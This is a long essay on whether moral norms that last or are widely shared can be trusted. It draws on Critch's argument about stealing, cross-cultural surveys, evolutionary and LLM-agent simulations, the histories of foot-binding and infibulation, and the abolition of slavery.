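The result depends on who is in P. One of Critch's readers, who had lived in Paris for most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame. Critch makes P as broad as possible to remove such local habits from moral questions. It includes every plausible kind of intelligent civilization, although he doesn't claim to know that any particular one exists. These civilizations share no landmarks or history, so they would have to rely on simple facts that any civilization could discover.

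### Why the answer is "bad"

Critch defines stealing in terms that could apply to almost any intelligent being. A thief takes resources from someone capable of mutual coordination, without their permission and in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The definition excludes stable forms of predation and parasitism. The argument then has five steps.

1. It is easy to imagine a successful civilization that condemns stealing. Farmers need to know that they will still have their seed in spring, and even a single cell needs its chemical processes not to interfere with each other too much.
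2. It is hard to imagine a successful civilization that considers stealing good. Everyone would have to spend so much on guarding their supplies that long-term plans would suffer. Even people who own everything in common need to know who is using the tractor on Tuesday.
3. This difference is easy to notice, because the case against stealing is short and the case for it needs strange assumptions.
4. Anyone trying to give the most common answer will expect others to notice the difference too, which makes "bad" the obvious choice.
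5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the answer on which such a broad population would agree.

The first two steps rely on what Critch calls scale invariance. A norm is scale-invariant if it helps civilizations survive, grow or reproduce at successive levels of organization. "Don't steal" can apply to two children, two families, two countries or two planets. Critch expects norms like this to support larger civilizations, which then make up more of the population whose answers he is trying to predict.

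He makes a similar case for trade that benefits both sides. He grants that such trade can harm everyone else, as a price cartel does, and compares the problem to cancer, in which some cells thrive at the expense of the body. Cancer usually kills its host, so he thinks the comparison supports his point about what lasts at larger scales.

One weakness is that the definition of stealing already includes the harm it does to people's plans. Critch accepts that this makes the first steps nearly obvious. He is more interested in how a small difference between two arguments can grow into confident agreement once everyone is trying to agree. But this adds no new evidence about stealing. If the first two steps are wrong, the rest of the argument will make people more confident in a mistake.

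Critch gives an example of how this could happen. Suppose 10% of the population thinks something is good for a simple reason, 20% thinks it is bad for a simple reason, and 70% thinks it is good for a complicated reason. In total, 80% think it is good. Someone who understands only the simple reasons will see twice as much support for "bad" as for "good" and may give the wrong answer.

### Knowing the answer and following it

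Critch is predicting what a very broad population would say about stealing if its members were all trying to say the same thing, not arguing that stealing is bad. "Bad" here means only that stealing counts against a plan that involves it. A starving person might still be right to take a loaf of bread. Critch also doesn't claim that thieves never profit or that civilizations never gain from invading each other.

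He also separates recognizing a norm from endorsing it and following it. In some communities where he grew up, everyone knew that "bad" was the expected answer about premarital sex. People trying to match their neighbours' answers on a survey would have confidently chosen it, yet most of them were having premarital sex. A norm can therefore be the Schelling answer even if hardly anyone follows it.

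Wide agreement is weaker evidence of goodness if people agree out of fear. Another reader gave the example of a dictatorship. If a stranger asked passers-by there how the state should treat its critics, they might call for execution because any other answer could be dangerous. Everyone might expect everyone else to give that answer even if most people privately hated it. Civilizations that have never met would probably find it harder to intimidate each other, so the problem is smaller in the enormous population Critch considers. It remains in smaller populations, which are the only ones anybody can survey.

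### Stealing only from outsiders

The pirates would object that Critch has combined two questions, one about stealing from one's own group and one about stealing from outsiders. One reader suggested asking them separately. A civilization that lives by raiding might then expect wide agreement that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

Critch replied that stealing between groups is still stealing, one level up. Groups are members of a larger system, which can thrive through trade or destroy itself through conflict. A raiding civilization already knows why stealing is harmful among its own members, so it could work out why it is harmful among civilizations, even if it carried on raiding. He conceded that stealing from outsiders might be better than stealing from insiders, because people deal with outsiders less often.

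This reply is persuasive about what would be good for the larger system, but less so about what will survive, because there are fewer competitors at each higher level. Thousands of villages may have failed because their members kept robbing each other, but there are only about 200 countries today, and humanity has only one planet. We therefore have much more experience of what happens to villages when their members steal than of what happens to civilizations that steal. As another reader noted, laws are also harder to enforce at larger scales.

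Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, described a civilization that might never need a rule against stealing. Programmers who use AI agents often shut down an agent that is going wrong and give its resources to another. Dai imagined a civilization run like this, with countless agents all serving one central superintelligence. Asking an agent's permission before taking its resources would only waste time. The civilization would have gained control of its planet by conquest, or through mergers that its rivals accepted under threat. It might consider stealing good, or never think of it as a moral question.

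Critch responded by asking how often the programmer intervenes. If someone takes over after more than half of the small pieces of text an agent produces, it makes more sense to treat the person and the agent as parts of one larger agent, and moving money between your own pockets isn't theft. This deals fairly well with what happens inside Dai's civilization, but not with the conquest. If conquerors grow faster than their peaceful neighbours, they could make up much of the population whose answers Critch wants to predict. A reader of his earlier post *acausal normalcy* even argued that the moral norms of more powerful beings should get more weight. Critch thinks the population would still call conquest bad, for the same reasons as theft, but he admits that invasions probably happen.

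Victims who can't fight back or trade are a harder case. A reader proposed that the shared answer would allow powerful civilizations to exploit powerless sentient beings. Critch disagreed because he thought most beings would want a kind of insurance in case they became powerless themselves. He was less sure of this than of the rule against stealing. His definition of stealing covers only victims capable of mutual coordination, so the argument does little to protect a pig, which can't bargain and has no power to lose.

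Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind the discussion site LessWrong, asked why anyone should act on the answer. He suspected that the imagined civilizations would instead agree that everyone should follow their own sense of morality. Critch said this sounded reasonable and asked only that people give the shared answer some weight. Those who do will find more partners to cooperate with and avoid permanent hostility. These are good reasons for a pirate to leave a well-armed navy alone, but they are much weaker when the target is a fishing boat that poses little threat.

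### What 60 societies praise

Critch's civilizations are imaginary, but anthropologists have recorded the moral rules of many real societies. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse used these records in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019) to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property.

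The researchers chose 60 societies from six regions of the world, using a sample designed to limit the influence of societies on one another. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material about it, and at least one anthropologist had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about morality and found 962 judgements about the seven behaviours. In 961 of them, people considered the cooperative behaviour good.

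The one exception was an anthropologist's report that among the Chuuk, who live on islands in the western Pacific, stealing openly was "admirable in that it shows a person's dominance". Seven other paragraphs recorded that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues suggest that in this case, admiration for strength outweighed respect for property.

Almost complete agreement across 60 societies is impressive, but it could include societies that, like pirates, banned stealing only within the group. Under the instructions for classifying paragraphs, a rule against stealing "from your group at least" counted as respect for property. Siding with your group in a dispute and favouring its members also counted as cooperation. A society that praised honesty among neighbours and bravery in raids on the next valley would therefore have counted as cooperative for both.

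The method also made favourable judgements easy to find. A mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" alone counted as approval. Among other precautions, the researchers had a third person classify paragraphs without knowing the hypothesis. This person initially agreed well with them on property but poorly on fairness, mainly because he or she had counted ordinary sharing as fairness. They resolved the differences by discussion. On average, the researchers found evidence of only 4.4 of the seven values per society, so the survey shows that these values are common and rarely condemned, but not that every society has all of them.

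Some widespread norms are also hard to admire. The researchers treat revenge as a form of reciprocity and cite earlier surveys in which 90 of 168 societies considered vengeance by a family or clan legitimate. In 38 of them, it was a moral duty. Vengeance may discourage attacks, but in some feuds the person killed is only a relative of the wrongdoer.

A later study, *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024), covered more than four times as many societies. It used a computer program to search texts about 256 societies for words associated with the same seven values. Most of the values appeared in most of the societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of getting food. The results also matched the earlier classification by hand. But the texts came from the same archive, so any bias in what anthropologists chose to write down affects both studies.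 Word searches also can't easily show whom a rule protects, since a word such as "honest" looks the same whether people owe honesty to everyone or only to their relatives.

*Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of beliefs about divine punishment in 15 cultures, warns more generally that databases like this one often lack important information, may not cover a representative set of societies, and may use outdated categories. Curry and colleagues chose their societies carefully, which helps with the second problem but not with the others.

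Asking people directly gives better evidence about outsiders. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, asked people to judge descriptions of wrongdoing. People tended to judge an act less harshly if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved of it. They may have agreed with the rule in general but cared less about breaches that didn't affect their own community. This is evidence against assuming that a norm found everywhere also applies to everyone.

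### Generosity at home and war abroad

Hostility to outsiders might have helped generosity evolve, which would make it more than a gap in an otherwise good morality. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles explored this possibility in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), using a mathematical model and computer simulations of many small groups.

Each person in the model has two inherited traits. An altruist pays a cost to provide a larger benefit that the whole group shares, while a non-altruist pays nothing. A tolerant person can gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, while a parochial person is hostile to them and gives up those gains. This makes four types of people:

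| | Tolerant | Parochial |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Helps the group and trades with outsiders | Helps the group and fights outsiders |
| Non-altruist | Keeps what they have and trades with outsiders | Is hostile to outsiders but leaves the fighting to others |

The results depend on how much altruism harms the altruist and helps others, how much people gain from trade, how many people migrate between groups and how many die in war. When two groups meet, they are more likely to be hostile if they have many parochial members. A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war if one side has many more fighters, and the side with more fighters usually wins. The winners' descendants then replace some of the losers.

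Within any one group, parochial altruists do worse than their neighbours. They give up resources to provide benefits that everyone enjoys, miss the gains from trade and risk death in battle. But they can still become more common across the whole population if their group wins wars. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and parochial altruists make up 60% of the first and 20% of the second, or 40% overall. Over a generation, these disadvantages reduce their share by 5 percentage points in each group, to 55% and 15%. Without a war, their overall share falls to 35%. If the first group wins a war and its descendants replace half of the second group, parochial altruists make up 35% of the second group and 45% of the whole population, up from 40% at the start.

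Choi and Bowles found that neither altruism nor parochialism was likely to succeed without the other. Tolerant altruists made sacrifices to help their group but didn't fight for it, and parochial non-altruists gave up trade without winning any wars. In the simulations, populations tended to spend long periods in one of two states. In one, most people were tolerant non-altruists, and groups traded peacefully. In the other, most were parochial altruists, and wars were much more common.

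These results count against the idea that a value which lasts within a group can be trusted between groups. Generosity and hostility survive together in the model, so if survival counts in favour of generosity, it counts in favour of hostility too. Tolerant altruists, who get on with both their neighbours and outsiders, as Critch would recommend, don't become common.

The model shows that this could have happened, not that it did. Choi and Bowles chose conditions they thought were realistic for people living shortly before and after farming began, but researchers disagree about how often people fought wars then. Critch could also object that the model includes people and groups but no competition between whole populations of groups. A population whose groups trade might outcompete one that wastes its resources on war, but the model can't test this. People have also extended concern to outsiders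 over long periods of history, so even if hostility once helped generosity spread, people don't have to keep the two together.

### Eight agents hunting for food

In Choi and Bowles's model, people follow fixed rules and can't think about whom to trust. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a simulation with agents that can. The agents run on a language model, GPT-5-mini, and live as prehistoric hunter-gatherers. They lose health over time and regain it by collecting plants or hunting animals. Hunting is dangerous but easier in a team. The agents can also talk, share food, have children, rob and fight.

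Each simulation starts with eight agents, two of each moral type:

- **Selfish** agents care only about themselves. They have children but don't look after them.
- **Kin-focused** agents care for their relatives and treat everyone else as a means to an end.
- **Reciprocal** agents care for others who show similar concern in return.
- **Universal** agents care for everyone, whatever the others are like.

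Children always inherit their parent's type. The researchers ran the simulation 20 times in four settings and recorded which types were still alive after 80 steps. More than one type could survive in the same run.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
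| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, the kin-focused agents survived most often. They got help from universal agents early on and used the extra resources to raise large families. Once a family was big enough, its members could support each other. Zhou and colleagues also saw this pattern when they repeated this setting with two other language models.

Scarcity favoured reciprocal agents, who shared food fairly among themselves and excluded those who didn't contribute. Selfish agents sometimes attacked each other because each expected no help from the other and saw it as a dangerous competitor. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish ones before they could become a threat.

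In the third setting, agents had one round of communication instead of two before acting. Kin-focused agents usually wanted a clear promise of teamwork before they joined a dangerous hunt, but often had no time to get one. Universal agents cooperated without a promise, and reciprocal agents could see which others were likely to be good partners.

Universal agents did best when agents couldn't see each other's types. Reciprocal agents sometimes mistook a cooperative agent for a selfish one and refused to work with it. Universal agents didn't need to judge anyone, and their behaviour was easy for others to interpret. Kin-focused agents could seem cooperative until others noticed that they helped only their families.

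Zhou and colleagues conclude that wider moral concern generally leads to better survival. The evidence points that way but is thin. Most settings had only four runs, so a single run separates three survivals from two. Even if universal agents had only a 50% chance of surviving when types were hidden, they would survive all four runs about 6% of the time. Selfish agents also had a handicap that has little to do with how they treated strangers. They didn't feed their children, who start with very little health and usually need food from a parent.

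The kin-focused agents are the ones in the simulation most like people who steal only from outsiders. They did best when they had generous agents to exploit and everyone had enough food, much as Harrington did well in Axelrod's tournament while it had weak opponents. Eighty steps may be too few to show whether they would eventually run out of generous neighbours. The simulation also has only one small band, so it can't show what would happen when two bands that are each generous to their own members compete for the same valley.

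### Darwin's bees

Which rules help groups at every level may depend on what kind of animal follows them. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that any social animal would develop a moral sense if it became as intelligent as us, but that its morality might be very different from ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters.

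The example is more realistic than it sounds. Male honeybees, or drones, mate with queens but don't gather food. When food becomes scarce in autumn, the workers drive the drones out of the hive to die, which leaves more honey for the winter. Honeybees also rob weaker hives when there are few flowers, and guard their own entrances against robbers. Colonies have combined close cooperation within the hive with theft from other hives for a very long time.

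Critch could reply that bees can't reason about norms, and that a civilization of intelligent bees might discover that its hives would all do better if they stopped robbing each other. That is plausible, because every hive has something to lose from robbery. It is less plausible that they would discover a similar reason to stop driving out the drones, because doing so helps the hive and a larger society of hives would have no obvious need to prevent it. An intelligent worker bee could therefore follow a rule that works at every level of her society and still do something terrible to her brothers. We can object to the custom by counting the drones' interests, but not by appealing to the hive's survival.

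## Foot-binding, a harmful custom that lasted for centuries

People have also kept up customs that did terrible harm to their own relatives. When a Chinese girl was between about five and eight, her mother would typically bend the four smaller toes under each foot, force the sole towards the heel, and wrap the foot in a tight bandage day and night. The aim was a foot about four inches long. The political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) writes in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* that the first six to ten years were extremely painful, and that complications included ulcers, gangrene and paralysis. He cites an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died as a result.

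The first clear record of foot-binding is an eleventh-century poem in praise of a dancer. The custom spread from the imperial palace to the upper classes and then to poorer families, and from the capitals to the rest of the empire. It also became more extreme, until women with fashionable feet could no longer dance. Foot-binding was normal by the Ming dynasty, which began in 1368. In 1835, between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the area. The main exceptions were poor women who had to work in the fields or in workshops.

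The Manchus, who conquered China in the seventeenth century, banned foot-binding in 1665 and threatened severe penalties, but that ban and another in 1847 failed completely. When the custom did end in a particular place, it usually ended quickly. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the reported share with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These percentages must refer to girls who had just reached binding age, because many older women with bound feet were still alive.) People in the coastal cities gave up the custom early in the twentieth century, but in some inland villages it lasted until the middle of the century.

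Foot-binding lasted longer than many values that people admire. It continued for most of a thousand years, spread through an enormous population and outlasted several dynasties.

### A marriage convention

Mackie thinks foot-binding began as a way for emperors and other men with many wives and concubines to make sure that the women's children were theirs, since a woman who can hardly walk will find it difficult to meet a lover. Lower-status families then copied the practice so that their daughters could marry upwards. An ordinary man with one wife had little use for such precautions, but by then parents believed that no respectable family would accept a bride with natural feet. In 1865, the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that some Chinese people considered foot-binding useless but felt they had to do it for a proper marriage.

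A small model with invented numbers shows how this could keep the custom going. Suppose binding a daughter's feet costs a family 2, which includes her pain as her parents see it. Leaving her feet alone costs 5p, where p is the share of families who bind, because those families want brides with bound feet. Parents therefore bind when

5p > 2, or p > 0.4

If everyone binds, each family loses 2, but a family that stopped on its own would lose 5. If nobody binds, nobody loses anything, and a family that started on its own would lose 2. Both situations are equilibria, but every family would prefer the one without foot-binding. The families that bind are stuck like the standing concert audience. Mackie points out, however, that a whole column of people might agree to sit and find that the comfort makes up for a poorer view.

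The model may also explain why bans failed. When everyone binds, a fine has to take more than 3 from a family on average to change its mind. If the fine is 10 but officials collect it from only a quarter of offenders, a family that binds loses an average of 2.5 to the fine and 4.5 in total. That is still less than 5, so every family keeps binding.

A pledge works differently. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. If 50 families make this promise and marry only among themselves, p is zero for them, even if everyone else in the county still binds. Their main problem is having few potential husbands and wives to choose from. If the narrower choice leaves each family worse off by 1, they still do better than they would by binding, which is a loss of 2. If it leaves them worse off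 by 3, they need more members before the pledge is worth keeping. Each new family gives the others more choice, so members have a reason to recruit.

Families outside the association will stop by themselves once p falls below 0.4, when more than 60% of families have already stopped. If education leads parents to rate the harm of binding as 3 instead of 2, the threshold rises to 0.6, and only a little over 40% of families have to stop first. The reformers explained that the rest of the world managed without foot-binding, and they also collected pledges. One society, founded in 1897, eventually had 300,000 members.

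Mackie also proposed using pledges against infibulation, the most severe form of female genital cutting, which involves removing part of a girl's genitals and closing most of the opening. He cites a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students in which 60% of the women thought genital cutting should end, but 66% planned to have it done to their daughters. At least 26% must therefore have opposed the custom and still planned to follow it. In 1998, Mackie learned that villages in Senegal had invented a similar pledge without knowing about his theory, and that nearby villages were starting to devise their own. This makes it more plausible that pledges can end a custom, though it doesn't prove that they ended foot-binding.

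### Punishing people who don't punish

In Mackie's account, nobody has to go to any trouble to enforce foot-binding. Parents turn down a bride with natural feet because they think she would be a bad match for their son. Many other customs depend on people willing to punish offenders, even though punishing them takes effort and can make enemies.

Boyd and Richerson explained how this could work in their 1992 paper on how punishment can sustain "cooperation (or anything else)". In their model, people punish those who break a rule, those who fail to punish rule-breakers, and those who fail to punish these non-punishers. Once nearly everyone behaves like this, people are better off following and enforcing the rule than refusing to do either.

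Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, set out a related model that makes the conditions easy to see. Suppose a village has n families, and following a custom costs each of them C. A share q of the families punish anyone who breaks it. Each of them forgets to do so with probability e, and otherwise makes the offender lose s. Following the custom pays if

n × q × (1 − e) × s > C

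Suppose a village has 50 families, everyone punishes, each punishment makes the offender lose 0.2, and people forget 2% of the time. Someone who breaks the custom can expect to lose 9.8, so they are better off following it even if that means losing 2. If only 20% of the families punished, the expected loss would be 1.96, and breaking the custom would be slightly better than following it. Enforcement therefore has to be fairly common to sustain the custom.

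The formula doesn't include how much the custom helps or harms the village. Everyone shares that benefit or harm equally, whether or not they follow the custom, so it cancels when we compare the payoffs of those who do and those who don't. (The model leaves out the small share each person gets back from their own contribution.) The custom is equally stable whether the village gains 10, gains nothing or loses 10 from it. Bad arrangements can last here for much the same reason as in the folk theorem.

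The families also need a reason to keep punishing. Boyd and Richerson argue that people who fail to punish must be punished too, as must anyone who fails to punish them, and so on. At every step, failing to punish must leave people worse off than punishing does. Henrich and Boyd doubt that people carry this on without end, and argue that a slight tendency to copy the majority can sustain punishment instead. When hardly anyone breaks the rule, people who never punish are only slightly better off than those who do, so people who copy the successful have little reason to imitate them.

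People who copy the majority will preserve a harmful custom as readily as a helpful one. Suppose a custom leaves its followers worse off, people make mistakes 2% of the time, and punishing someone hurts the punisher half as much as the person punished. If everyone starts out following the custom and punishing offenders, the custom can last even when copying the majority has only about 1% of the weight in how people learn and copying whoever does best has the other 99%. Without punishment, copying the majority would need more than 50% of the weight.

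If this is how a custom survives, good and bad customs may be equally likely to last, in which case we can't judge a custom by its age. A defender could reply that villages with harmful customs will lose out to villages with better ones, and Henrich and Boyd do think competition between groups helps cooperation spread. But this can take a very long time. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) note in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* that institutions changed almost imperceptibly for most of human history, and that people with the same environment and technology often have quite different ones. A group's victory also doesn't always spread its customs. The Manchus opposed foot-binding, but it survived more than two centuries of their rule after they conquered China.

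### A daughter at the spinning wheel

Families may have had a more practical reason to bind their daughters' feet. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) draws on interviews with more than 7,000 elderly women, mostly from villages in 12 inland provinces. Among those born before 1943, 57% had had their feet bound, if only briefly. Many had also spun thread, woven cloth or made other goods before they married, for their own household or to sell or exchange.

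Outside Sichuan, girls who did this work commercially were 1.24 times as likely to have bound feet as girls who didn't, after accounting for differences such as birth year, county and family wealth. In Sichuan, they were 1.05 times as likely. When Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips checked the results by repeatedly resampling their data, the link remained clear in Sichuan but narrowly failed the test in the other provinces, perhaps because different kinds of handwork mattered in different regions.

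These girls contributed to their parents' households. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips estimate that a girl who learned to spin at about 11 produced 139 grams of cotton thread a day if she did commercial work, or 96 grams if she spun only for her household. This work lost its value when factories began to send cheap thread and cloth into the countryside by rail, road and river. In some markets, raw cotton sold for more than the thread women spun from it. According to Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, foot-binding ended when these goods arrived, which would explain why it disappeared at different times in different counties.

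The evidence doesn't show exactly how binding helped. It may have kept young girls indoors and at their work, but overall, those with bound feet spun neither more nor less per day than those without. The link could also exist because families that could afford cotton and a spinning wheel were better able to keep a daughter out of the fields. The researchers measured wealth only roughly, by whether a family owned land, a house or a draft animal.

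Some findings are still difficult for Mackie's account to explain. Earlier research had found that for most women in the early twentieth century, bound feet made no significant difference to whether they married or whether they married into a richer family. Parents could have kept up the convention because they wrongly believed it mattered for marriage, but women went on believing this even as foot-binding ended, so the belief alone was not enough to sustain the custom. The anthropologist Hill Gates also found that women almost never remembered hearing any campaigning against foot-binding. Mackie replies that the campaigns may have influenced villages indirectly, through the example of the elite.

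Other findings are less of a problem for Mackie. Women who had heard of a ban as girls were just as likely to have had bound feet, but he never thought that bans alone would work. Some women remembered unbinding their feet to avoid a fine and binding them again later. A mother's bound feet also predicted her daughter's more strongly than the daughter's commercial work did. This is consistent with families copying the custom, although it may partly reflect the skill that binding required. The interviews came from inland areas, so they can't show what happened in the coastal cities where the reformers were most active.

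Both explanations could be partly right, as Mackie himself suggests. If h is what parents gain from a daughter's handwork by binding her feet, they bind when

5p + h > 2

With h at 1, families bind as long as more than 20% of the others do. If factory thread reduces h to 0, the threshold rises to 40%. Every family could still be stuck binding (p = 1), but reformers would have to persuade just over 60% of families to stop, instead of just over 80%. With h at 3, parents would bind even if nobody else did, so a pledge would achieve nothing until the price of thread fell.

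If Mackie is right, a custom can last for centuries even when nearly every family would be better off without it. If foot-binding instead lasted because of handwork, its survival is evidence that it was useful, but only to the parents who made the decision. In *How moral progress happens* (2022), the forum writer rosehadshar uses foot-binding to ask how far economic changes drive moral progress. If cheap thread ended the custom, its disappearance is only weak evidence that people's values had improved.

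### If families could act together

A defender of robust values could object that foot-binding was never robust in the relevant sense. It survived because any family that stopped alone would have been worse off, and families stopped as soon as they could do so together. On this view, we should trust a value only if it would survive when groups of people are free to talk, make agreements and change at the same time.

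This is a good objection to Mackie's version of the custom. In the model, all the families gain 2 if they stop together, so foot-binding fails the stricter test. But some good arrangements fail it too. The owners of the two petrol stations would stop competing on price if they could safely agree to, but that wouldn't show that the competition was bad for drivers. So we need to know whether the people making the agreement include everyone it affects.

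The same question arises about foot-binding if parents gained enough from handwork. If h is 3 and the loss from binding is still 2, each family gains 1 from binding even if nobody else does it. Parents who met to discuss the custom would agree to keep it. The result changes only if we give more weight to the daughters, who had to live with the damage and were usually too young to take part in any agreement.

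People also need to know what they are agreeing to. Mackie describes a "belief trap", in which people don't discover that a belief is false because testing it seems too risky. Sudanese women with infibulation told a researcher that they urinated normally, then said it took about 15 minutes, which they also considered normal. All the women they knew had had the same operation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Their agreement would be much better evidence if they knew how other women lived.

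Another defence is that parents' concern for their daughters was the robust value, and foot-binding was only a misguided way to act on it. In UC San Diego's *It Takes a Village or 10*, Mackie similarly says that parents who practise genital cutting do it out of love for their daughters, and will stop for the same reason. This is a persuasive account of the parents' motives, but the demand that women be chaste and obedient lasted just as long as that love. So to decide which of these values deserves our trust, we have to look at how each affects women.

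The defender's argument now depends on whether people would still accept foot-binding if they understood its effects, could act together and gave proper weight to the girls' interests, rather than on how long the custom lasted. Foot-binding would have failed this test of endorsability in 1600, about three centuries before the custom ended.

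## The abolition of slavery and the widening of moral concern

Unlike foot-binding, which was the custom of one country, slavery existed in most of the world for thousands of years. Nearly four thousand years ago, the laws of King Hammurabi of Babylon made it a capital crime to shelter a runaway slave. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) quotes Aristotle, who thought of capturing slaves as a kind of hunting, and the Book of Exodus, under which a master who beat a slave went unpunished if the slave got up again after a day or two. In 1700, someone who judged institutions by how long and how widely they had lasted would have ranked slavery near the top.

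No country's law now allows one person to own another. Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery, did so in 1981. The International Labour Organization estimates that 27.6 million people were still in forced labour in 2021, but those responsible usually hide it or call it something else, and hardly anyone defends it in public.

Abolition is the best historical evidence for trusting values that hold across more people, because the usual defences of slavery ignored what enslaved people thought. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, able to follow other people's reasoning but not to plan their own lives. Slaveholders in the American South later made similar claims about black people, without asking the enslaved whether they agreed.

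In a private note from the 1850s, Abraham Lincoln worked out what follows if arguments for slavery apply to everyone. If lighter skin gives a man the right to enslave others, he must become the slave of the first person he meets whose skin is lighter than his. If greater intelligence gives him the right, he must become the slave of the first person he meets who is more intelligent. If benefiting from slavery gives him the right, anyone who would benefit from enslaving him may do so. The slaveholder is in the same position as Hare's creditor, who has to accept his own rule when he is in debt.

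A slaveholder could answer that what counts is race, not shade of skin, so his rule could never make him a slave. But then he would have to explain why race should matter. He would probably cite intelligence or character, and Lincoln's argument would apply again.

People whose views had not been counted also opposed slavery. Enslaved people in Haiti rebelled in 1791, and the country became independent in 1804. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a widely read account of his life in 1789. In 1792, about 390,000 people signed petitions asking the British Parliament to end the slave trade. Britain banned the trade in 1807 and then tried to stop other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that this campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. A country acting only in its own interest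 would probably have given up much sooner.

### Why concern might keep widening

The historian W. E. H. Lecky wrote in 1869 that people's goodwill at first covers only their family, then spreads to a class, a nation, a group of nations, all humanity and finally animals. The philosopher Peter Singer tried to explain this pattern in *The Expanding Circle* (1981).

Singer thinks natural selection gave our ancestors concern for their relatives and for people who returned favours, as well as the ability to reason, which can lead people further than they meant to go. A hunter who wants more of the meat needs a reason the others could accept, not just "because it's me". If he says he did most of the work, the same reason may favour somebody else next week. People who argue like this may come to see their own interests as one set among many in the group, and later their group as one among many.

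Logic alone doesn't force anyone to take the last step. A man can consistently put his own tribe first, as long as he accepts that others will put theirs first. To go further, he has to see that belonging to a different tribe is not a good reason to treat someone worse.

Huemer thinks people can see this, and that history shows them doing so. He defines liberal values as treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Societies have moved towards these values on many issues at once. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. There were no democracies by modern standards in 1800, but about half of all countries were democracies by the time he wrote. Most governments no longer routinely torture suspects, and women can vote almost everywhere.

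He compares this with science. Ancient Egyptians believed that the Earth was the child of Sky and Moisture, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now agree about how it formed. If there are moral truths, and people have some unreliable ability to recognize them, we should expect moral beliefs too to differ widely at first and slowly converge.

In Huemer's account, moral progress begins with people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's mistakes, even if they miss others. These people tend to argue well and to have influential jobs, so others gradually accept their views, and the next generation of reformers can build on them. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century that Christians should tolerate other religions but thought atheists could not be trusted to keep promises. Once people had accepted toleration for believers, it was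 easier to extend it to atheists.

On this view, slavery ended because it was unjust. Huemer means that if moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would eventually recognize its injustice and abolish it.

The weak point in Huemer's argument is the premise that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate. Someone who believed in aristocracy could describe the last two centuries as a steady decline. Huemer therefore relies heavily on the fact that so many societies changed in the same direction, which he thinks would be a remarkable coincidence if no moral truth explained it.

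### Wealth, power and imitation

These changes influenced one another, so it seems less of a coincidence that they moved in the same direction. In 1840, the World Anti-Slavery Convention in London refused to seat women as delegates. Two of the American women there, Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, went on to organize the Seneca Falls convention on women's rights in 1848. The campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage also shared members, arguments and methods.

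Countries influenced one another too, sometimes by force. Brazil outlawed the import of slaves in 1850, after British warships had entered its ports to seize slave ships. The Sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market in 1873 under threat of a British blockade. Because of this influence, the abolition dates that Huemer charts for 49 countries are not 49 independent pieces of evidence.

Economic change may explain why abolition happened when it did. Aristotle already knew of people who thought slavery was unjust, so it is hard to see why a moral discovery would have taken another two thousand years to have much effect. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argued in 2010 that abolitionists succeeded only when wage labour offered a practical alternative. *The dynamics of moral progress* similarly argues that the main cause was a change in people's economic circumstances and in what they could know.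 But the simplest economic explanation, that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable, is probably wrong. In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher showed that Britain's slave colonies were still valuable when Parliament banned the slave trade.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, emphasizes power. On this account, early hunter-gatherers overthrew their bullying leaders and set up fairly equal societies. Farming brought back hierarchy, with rulers whose armies made them much harder to remove. Most people never liked being abused and demanded better treatment whenever they could. As societies became safer and richer, people also found it easier to empathize with one another. Cofnas concludes that self-interest and empathy can explain the spread of liberal values without appeal to moral truth. Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, goes further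 and argues that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, cannot account for moral progress.

Self-interest explains why enslaved people rebelled, but not why so many British people who would never be slaves signed petitions on their behalf. Empathy explains the petitions better, but it also makes it less clear that moral truth played no part. If cruelty is wrong because of what it does to the victim, empathy can help people notice what is wrong with it. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that the self-interest explanation has a hole, because self-interest could lead people towards moral truths if those truths are about what it is rational for people to accept given their own interests.

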